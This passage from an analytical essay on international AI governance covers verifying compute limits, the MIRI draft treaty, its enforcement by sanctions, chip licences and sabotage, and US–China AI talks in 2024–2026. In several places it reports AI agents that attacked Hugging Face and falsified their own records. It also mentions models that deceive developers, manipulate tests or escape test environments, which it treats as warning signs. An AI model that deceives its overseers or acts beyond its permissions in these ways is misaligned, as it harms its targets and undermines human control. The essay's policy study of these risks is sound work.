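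A working verification system could also do harm. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A government could turn monitoring devices meant for a treaty on its own companies. Some proposed chips would run at full speed only with a regularly renewed licence, so whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large amounts of computing, examine the devices closely for hidden functions, and require several parties to approve any use of the devices for enforcement. But a party that must approve a penalty can also block it, as Russia did in the Security Council to shield Syria.

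Much of the next stage of research would be cheap compared with the data centres it concerns. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military research agency, could pay for it. They also want companies to volunteer for pilot programmes and experts to attack the designs before anyone relies on them. Some public money has already gone into the field. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned in 2025. Harack and colleagues propose prizes for people who find flaws. They also propose that engineers from rival states work together, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one gateway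 and one server to check the results would be enough to demonstrate their design, so a first joint trial could be small.

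## Draft treaties and the means of enforcing them

If a monitor in a Chinese data centre signalled forbidden training, the United States would have to decide whether to believe the signal and how to respond. Most technical studies of AI verification do not cover these decisions. Scher and Thiergart, for example, want verification and enforcement together to make cheating much harder, perhaps by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long, but they leave enforcement out of their study.

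The fullest draft treaty that covers enforcement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and fear that building it with current methods could lead to human extinction. They want to stop progress towards it until it is safe to continue, which might take decades. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty.

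### What the draft would forbid

The main limits are on the amount of computing used in a training run. Scher and colleagues compare these limits with what 16 Nvidia H100 chips could do.

| Computing in one training run | Rule | Time 16 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to a week |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | More than a week |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | More than ten weeks |
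| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | More than two years |

The general ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have forbidden it. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medicine.

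A developer that wanted to train a model using an amount of computing between the lowest and highest limits would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, so each government could stop any such run in the other's territory.

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues' own timetable suggests that 120 days is too short. Under it, authorities would monitor clusters of over 10,000 chips on the first day, over 1,000 by day 10 and over 100 by day 100, but would register the smallest only in the second year. A government that searched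 honestly could still be in breach on day 121 because of the kind of time lag that Chayes and Chayes describe.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, spread training over unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, which would be much harder to notice.

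Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their control over chips and their records on researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is weaker the further away superintelligence is. If it is decades away, the treaty would create surveillance powers long before the danger they are meant to prevent.

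### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. If a treaty fixes a limit C and efficiency improves g times a year, then after t years a developer who obeys the limit can train a model that would originally have needed:

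C × gᵗ

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to C units of computing can do after two years what required 9C at the start. At a hypothetical rate of 16 times a year, the developer could do what required 256C. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

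The draft's ban would let a developer use up to 10²⁴ FLOP. After a little over four years of progress at the threefold yearly rate, that much compute could achieve what required 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. At the sixteenfold rate, this would take 20 months. Negotiators could keep capability constant by lowering the limit, but after four years of threefold progress they would have to ban runs that 16 H100s can finish in about a week. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

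The draft relies mainly on its research restrictions. If they worked perfectly, g would fall to 1 and the limit would hold. The head of the technical body could also lower the limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A government whose researchers had secretly found a more efficient method would have good reason to withhold approval.

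A treaty also gives less time to respond to cheating as it ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading state that pauses while a follower may secretly continue. The leader is safe if it can detect the cheating and restart its own work before the follower catches up:

detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time

(If the agreed pause would end sooner than that, the leader only needs to compare the rest of the pause with the catch-up time.) Because computing supply keeps growing even while both sides comply, the catch-up time in the model falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. If detection takes five months and a restart takes three, the total of eight months is fast enough in the first year but more than two months too slow after the second. The parties would have to respond faster each year, schedule an earlier end to the pause or add other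 safeguards. The MIRI draft would allow one such safeguard, a cap on the yearly production of AI chips.

### From complaint to force

An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would decide the most important questions by consensus. A complaint could go through four steps:

1. A state tells another what it suspects. The accused must acknowledge this within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days.
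2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complainant can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
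4. Protective Actions can include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The second and third steps would probably fail if the suspect were the United States or China, because either could veto them. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft lets a single refusal stop an inspection, whereas the Convention requires a three-quarters vote to do so.

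However, a member state could take Protective Actions without the Council's permission whenever it had "credible evidence" that someone was violating the treaty in order to build superintelligence. In a dispute between the two superpowers, the treaty therefore has no effective step between an unanswered complaint and unilateral action. Under the draft, force is a last resort, and except in emergencies states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that used force would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the attacker could veto a finding against itself.

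The steps are also slow compared with the fastest breaches. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day, well before the accused had to explain itself. A run just over the limit would be very unlikely to produce a superintelligence, so there would normally be time to investigate, but a rival that could not tell how far the run had gone might not want to wait.

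States that never joined the treaty would also face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They justify force against outsiders as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would reject this, because the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one.

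### Leaving the treaty, and building up to it

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, twice what the INF Treaty required. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and other states could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. A superpower that had decided to leave would be unlikely to give up this equipment first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

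The treaty has no end date, though Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of success in controlling AI systems and a cautious global project that every country could monitor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also considers other exit conditions, including a fixed time limit and an absence of AI-related incidents. It cites the START nuclear treaty, which had a 15-year term and could be extended by five years, as perhaps the closest precedent. A fixed term is easy to verify, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem, and each side would know when to be ready to race.

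In one possible path to the treaty, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps. The early stages require little of either country, so by Downs and colleagues' reasoning, even perfect compliance would not show that either would accept a halt.

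### How certain is certain enough?

The draft does not say how strong "credible evidence" must be. It also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This could include a university that miscounted how much computing it used.

Even a good monitor can produce many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 sites hide forbidden training, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of the guilty sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag 45 guilty sites and about 48 innocent ones, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags a site, the chance that the site is guilty rises to about 94 per cent. Inspectors can easily do this second check unless the suspect can veto their visit.

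How much certainty a government needs depends on what it would do with the finding. Let E be the harm from acting against an innocent party and B the harm that acting against a guilty one would prevent. If q is the probability of guilt, acting is worthwhile when:

q ≥ E / (E + B)

A mistaken request for an explanation does very little harm, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify one. If a mistaken air strike would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the government should be at least 50 per cent sure of guilt before it strikes. But if it fears extinction and believes a justified strike would prevent 99 times as much harm as a mistaken one would do, a 1 per cent chance of guilt is enough. A rival that does not share this fear would see such a strike as unprovoked aggression. The parties can disagree about privacy or censorship and still keep a treaty like this one, but they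 need similar views of the danger, or at least a standard of evidence fixed in advance.

Uncertainty about the technology makes mistakes more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on AI that can match people at most tasks. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger may be a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and countries neglect safety. If Kreps is right, a halt lasting decades would need unusually good monitoring, because it would prolong the uncertainty she fears.

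### Withholding chips and markets

Trade penalties are the mildest form of enforcement that could still hurt. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell countries outside the treaty AI chips or the machines that make them, so access to chips would be a reward for joining. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it would have to restore some sales before it could threaten to stop them. China could apply pressure of its own by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

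Sanctions have had mixed results against nuclear programmes. The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after the country accepted limits on its programme in 2015, but sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme.

A government can impose trade penalties on moderate evidence, because it can lift them if the accusation proves wrong. In the meantime, the accused country's companies bear most of the cost and foreign suppliers lose sales. Penalties that stay in place whatever the accused does are useless for enforcement. China already suspects that AI safety would be a pretext for such penalties. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

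### Chips that need permission to run

AI chips could enforce a rule themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two kinds of agreement that use chips with secure processors. In one, the chips would only help prove compliance, and states would punish a breach by other means, for instance by no longer complying themselves. The other would create international rules that the hardware could help enforce.

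Scher and colleagues mention two ways to make withdrawal from their treaty harder. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut the centres down, or new chips could require continuing approval from several states. Under the second arrangement, nobody would have to prove a breach, because the chips would stop working without that approval. A mistaken shutdown would harm the operator and its customers, which might include hospitals.

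The hard part is deciding who controls the licences that keep the chips running. If the United States and China can each refuse to renew a licence, either can cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated quarrel over Taiwan. If both must agree to refuse, a country that cheats can block the refusal and keep its own chips running. A panel of seven states that renewed licences by majority vote could avoid both problems, but the superpowers would have to accept that smaller countries could outvote them. Anyone who hacked the system would also be able to stop the chips.

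A licence cannot stop older chips that lack the lock, or chips a state secretly makes without it. Scher and colleagues also expect that mechanisms secure enough to resist capable governments would take another two to five years to develop.

### The threat of sabotage

States could also deter each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state holds back from a dangerous AI project because it expects rivals to sabotage the project. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and say it may soon exist between major powers. They say they are not calling for attacks, and argue that the threat of sabotage, if governments maintain it carefully, can discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

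Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe an escalating series of possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply them. They cite as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. None of these countries could retaliate with an arsenal like China's or America's.

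Barnett and Scher note that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. But a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller lists concealment and stronger defences among the ways to discourage an attack. Concealment would also make the registers and inspections in the MIRI draft less reliable. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that monitored clusters would be easier to disable, but a government might refuse to declare its clusters for that reason. This is an example of the security requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model.

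*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage risks military escalation. If better defences make hacking and covert sabotage impossible, missile strikes are the only option left, which would be dangerously unstable. Mueller adds that a state may not know who attacked it, so it cannot reliably deter covert attacks by threatening to retaliate. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

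When states use sabotage to enforce limits on AI, each government decides in secret how much evidence justifies an attack. A mistaken attack harms the target first, and may harm everyone else if the target retaliates. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the question of evidence, because governments can usually recognise a nuclear attack but may have no clear sign that a training run is about to become dangerous.

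### Is arms control the wrong tool?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors could not check one without exposing secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets.

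David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, contrasts China with the Soviet Union and rejects an AI deal with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, favour talks in which experts exchange testing methods and ways to reduce risks, without binding commitments.

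AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This argument is persuasive for declared sites but much less so for hidden ones. Sacks is right that the United States could not verify such limits today, although Harack and colleagues think five years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable.

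The dead-zone argument is strongest against rules that treat military AI differently from civilian AI. A limit on all large training runs avoids that problem, because an inspector can measure how much computing a run uses without asking what the model is for. But such a limit also stops harmless projects, a drawback that Scher and colleagues concede. The exceptions they would allow for medicine and self-driving cars would require inspectors to ask about purpose again.

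### Shared warning signs and agreed brakes

Wagman proposes a narrower pact in which the United States and China would agree in advance on signs that AI was approaching a catastrophic capability too fast for safeguards to keep up. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching that capability. She considers this more realistic than a permanent global speed limit.

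Her possible signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in computing. Another is any development practice that makes it much harder for people to see what increasingly independent systems are doing.

Under such a pact, a slowdown would not require proof of a breach. A false warning would mainly cause delay, which both countries would share if they slowed together. This makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence than a sanction, let alone a strike, would require. But if only the country with the warning sign had to slow, it would bear the whole delay and have a strong reason to hide the sign.

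The signs could be hard to interpret. As with METR's time horizons, the same model could trigger the brakes under one scoring rule but not under another. Outsiders might notice a large increase in computing, but only someone inside a company can tell how much of its research is done by AI. Wagman thinks embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem, though she acknowledges that they do not tell one government what the other's laboratories are doing.

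The pact would still need a penalty for a government that refused to slow down. But if both sides had agreed on the warning sign and the test beforehand, they would have less to argue about when the sign appeared. The complaining government could then impose trade penalties for a specific broken promise, without first proving that the other side's model was dangerous.

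## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to much less than the pact Wagman proposes. They had an official dialogue, a plan to warn each other about AI incidents, and two understandings that people should control certain military decisions. They had not agreed on any limit, test or penalty.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI in national security since 2019. These talks helped prepare the first meeting on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military uses, but American officials said afterwards that they had raised the misuse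 of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having said it. But they did not explain what human control requires. A president who ordered a launch because a computer had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have made the decision himself. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its weapons.

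### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States had not yet issued a matching statement.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent then declared the dialogue on AI established. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

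Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these exchanges within the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and He are economic officials, and the same teams negotiate tariffs. This gives them more to bargain with, since they could exchange a chip licence for a safety measure, but a dispute over tariffs could also halt the AI talks.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had proposed a joint statement on AI by the two presidents. Instead, each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while China's State Council said they had agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in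 November". Both governments promised a channel for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council did not adopt it.

These differences hardly matter while the parties have promised only to talk, but they would in a treaty that set limits. If a treaty limited "superintelligence" in Scher and colleagues' narrower sense, a developer could argue that the limit did not apply to any existing model.

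In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the next round to 27 November. If that round took place, neither government appears to have published results by early December.

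### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would let a drone choose a single target by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first would rule out.

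The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. If the United States accused China of breaking the understanding, China could reply that it had never agreed to Bessent's version.

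Even if the two governments agreed on a text, they would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. If an officer had to approve or reject 300 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift, for example, each would get two minutes. A log would show that a person had approved every strike, but not whether that person had seriously considered any of them.

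American policy was moving in two directions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the summit and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations". But in Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which could comply with the looser version of the Shenzhen understanding but might struggle with the stricter one.

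Contacts between the armed forces are more developed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a November meeting where officers reviewed how well both sides had followed existing rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Another working group had met in Washington that month to discuss crisis communication. A memorandum on preventing accidents is taking longer, which The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes to differing views within the US administration. The same article reported in early December that Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

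### What the incident channel still needs

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could be the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises. He thinks it requires the two governments to recognise that both are vulnerable, but not to trust each other. In his view they would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. Another researcher, Manoj Harjani, pointed out that the plan does not involve private companies, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident.

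A working channel therefore needs four things, and most are missing.

| Requirement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI incident | In state laws, but not in a general federal law | Graded definitions for cybersecurity incidents; only guidance on loss of control |
| Duty on companies to report | To state agencies in California and, from January 2027, New York | Cybersecurity incidents and illegal AI-generated content |
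| Named recipient for the other government's warnings | None announced | None announced |
| Way to test a report | None agreed | None agreed |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side has said publicly what should happen after an alert.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the missing pieces matter. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, then for at least four days Beijing might have seen an attack coming from American computers while Washington had nothing to report, because OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion to its own agents.

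Californian law would not have helped much. OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July, so the law's 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 4 August to report, and the report would have gone to a state agency with no duty to tell Beijing. The company might not have had to report at all. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the July attack injured no one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents had done that.

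A Chinese company could fall into a similar gap. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they might not cover an experimental model inside a laboratory. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules would probably cover a large break-in, but they might not cover a model that deceived its developers without damaging a network.

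A government could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway model for its own deliberate attack on its rival. Because of that possibility, others might not believe an honest government's report. As a partial remedy, the sender could include a cryptographic commitment to the agents' records in its first warning and show investigators the relevant parts later. This would prove that nobody had changed the records since the warning, but not that they were accurate to begin with, and the July agents had falsified some of theirs.

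A good channel can also go unused. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, by a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon the next year, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. These cases suggest that Beijing sometimes uses silence to show displeasure. An AI channel would be more dependable if technical staff used it every week for minor incidents, because stopping a routine exchange would require a decision and be noticeable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking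 before they need the channel.

### Shared dangers, different rules

The two governments increasingly worry about the same AI risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for research on how to control AI. Earlier editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, also warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao writes that version 3.0 adds models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

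China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before launching some public services, a provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. It must also use lawful training data, label AI-generated content and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms. The Chinese state therefore has stronger legal powers than the US federal government to examine how a public service was trained. The US government relies mostly on developers' consent.

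Neither country gives an independent outsider a legal right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators by contract, and Amodei wants a law requiring such access. Zhao says that Chinese rules contain nothing equivalent. This makes a large practical difference to foreign governments, because China can read METR's publications about Anthropic, though it may not believe them, while the United States cannot read the files that Chinese companies submit to their regulators.

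The main disagreement about slowing down is between some American executives and both governments. Amodei and Altman want to pace the development of frontier AI. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". His adviser David Sacks said in September that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. That is an American official's account of the Chinese position, but it fits Beijing's objections to measures that would stop China from catching up. A country that is behind loses more from a freeze, because the freeze preserves its rival's lead.

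Chip controls intensify the conflict. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions on 16 November, and its licensing rule for overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent defended the controls as separate from the military understanding. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Frudd quotes his claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That claim is too broad, since an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Better evidence supports a narrower concern. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

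Bessent believes that staying ahead is itself a safety measure, which implies that restricting China's chips makes the world safer. To Beijing, the same restriction looks like containment. Chinese officials accuse Washington of trying to build a monopoly, and did so when they rejected its accusations about distillation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power. A Chinese official could believe that the United States does not want to strangle China and still conclude that American safety proposals are meant to preserve an American lead. The two governments can agree that loss of control is dangerous while disagreeing about whether preserving that lead makes the world safer.

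### Which safety work rivals can share

A government that fears helping its rival needs to know which exchanges are safe. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that the two countries share limited information about new threats and about ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. It recommends using the official dialogue for sensitive matters and unofficial talks for the rest. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri also suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

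Some AI safety work can also make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of an evaluation for offensive hacking. A developer could use the evaluation's targets and scoring method to train a model to hack by rewarding successful attempts. RAND's other example is mechanistic interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. Its main purpose is to make models safer, but it has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be particularly useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

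The two sides could reduce this risk by describing what kinds of ability they test for, how they stop a model from cheating and what result would worry them, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. Each could then build its own test, but different tests might lead the two governments to different verdicts on the same model.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares research areas by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. That seems right for methods that both sides must inspect anyway, since a rival could not trust a verification device whose design was secret. A partner might still learn how to defeat the device, so engineers would need to design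 it on the assumption that cheaters know how it works.

### A joint proposal for verification

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western experts together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors from both sides. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to judge what the two countries could verify. They begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. One such claim, given in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is that certain chips are running finished models and not training new ones.

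Shih and colleagues then discuss what they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three approaches as complementary. To see why a Verifier might want all three, suppose that both governments promise to test frontier models for biological misuse before release. The claim to check might be that the released version of a model took an agreed test and scored below an agreed limit.

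An outside assessor could oversee the test and question the staff. This could begin soon because it needs little new technology, but each government would have to trust the assessor. The assessor also could not easily tell whether the company later released a different version. To show that it had not, the company could commit cryptographically to the model's weights before the test and prove afterwards that the released weights matched. This proof would not cover a second, untested model running elsewhere in the data centre, but monitors on the chips, power supply or network would help detect one.

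Shih and colleagues also consider how the countries could develop these mechanisms together so that both trust the result. They acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Neither government has adopted the proposal. Its main advance is political, because Chinese and Western specialists have put their names to the same list of options. Negotiators could use that list without either side appearing to accept the other's plan.

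### The case against expecting much

Sceptics doubt that either government would let the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories. The two countries have never had anything like the American inspection post at Votkinsk, and both regard advanced AI as a source of military power. Even companies in the same country find mutual testing difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. Public models are the easiest case because anyone can already use them.

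But refusal need not be permanent. Both countries admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For years China refused, partly on grounds of state secrecy, to let the American audit regulator inspect the accounting firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors work in Hong Kong. China gave up an objection based on secrecy under economic pressure, though the stakes were lower than they would be with AI and the inspections went only one way.

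The other main worry is that governments will use the talks to gain an advantage. China could seek looser chip controls in exchange for promises that nobody can check. The United States could use questions about safety to learn how capable Chinese models are, or press China to restrict the open models that compete with American products. According to Asia Society, rivalry leaves any safety discussion open to suspicions about intent, access and relative advantage. These suspicions are reasonable, but they apply less to a warning about a runaway model than to an exchange of research, because a government that receives such a warning can protect its networks whatever the sender's motives.

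Suspicion can also end cooperation that is working. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ran a programme on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. It was much like the early exchanges now proposed for AI. In July 1998 their scientists jointly demonstrated the equipment in Beijing. Within a year the programme had collapsed amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American nuclear weapon designs.
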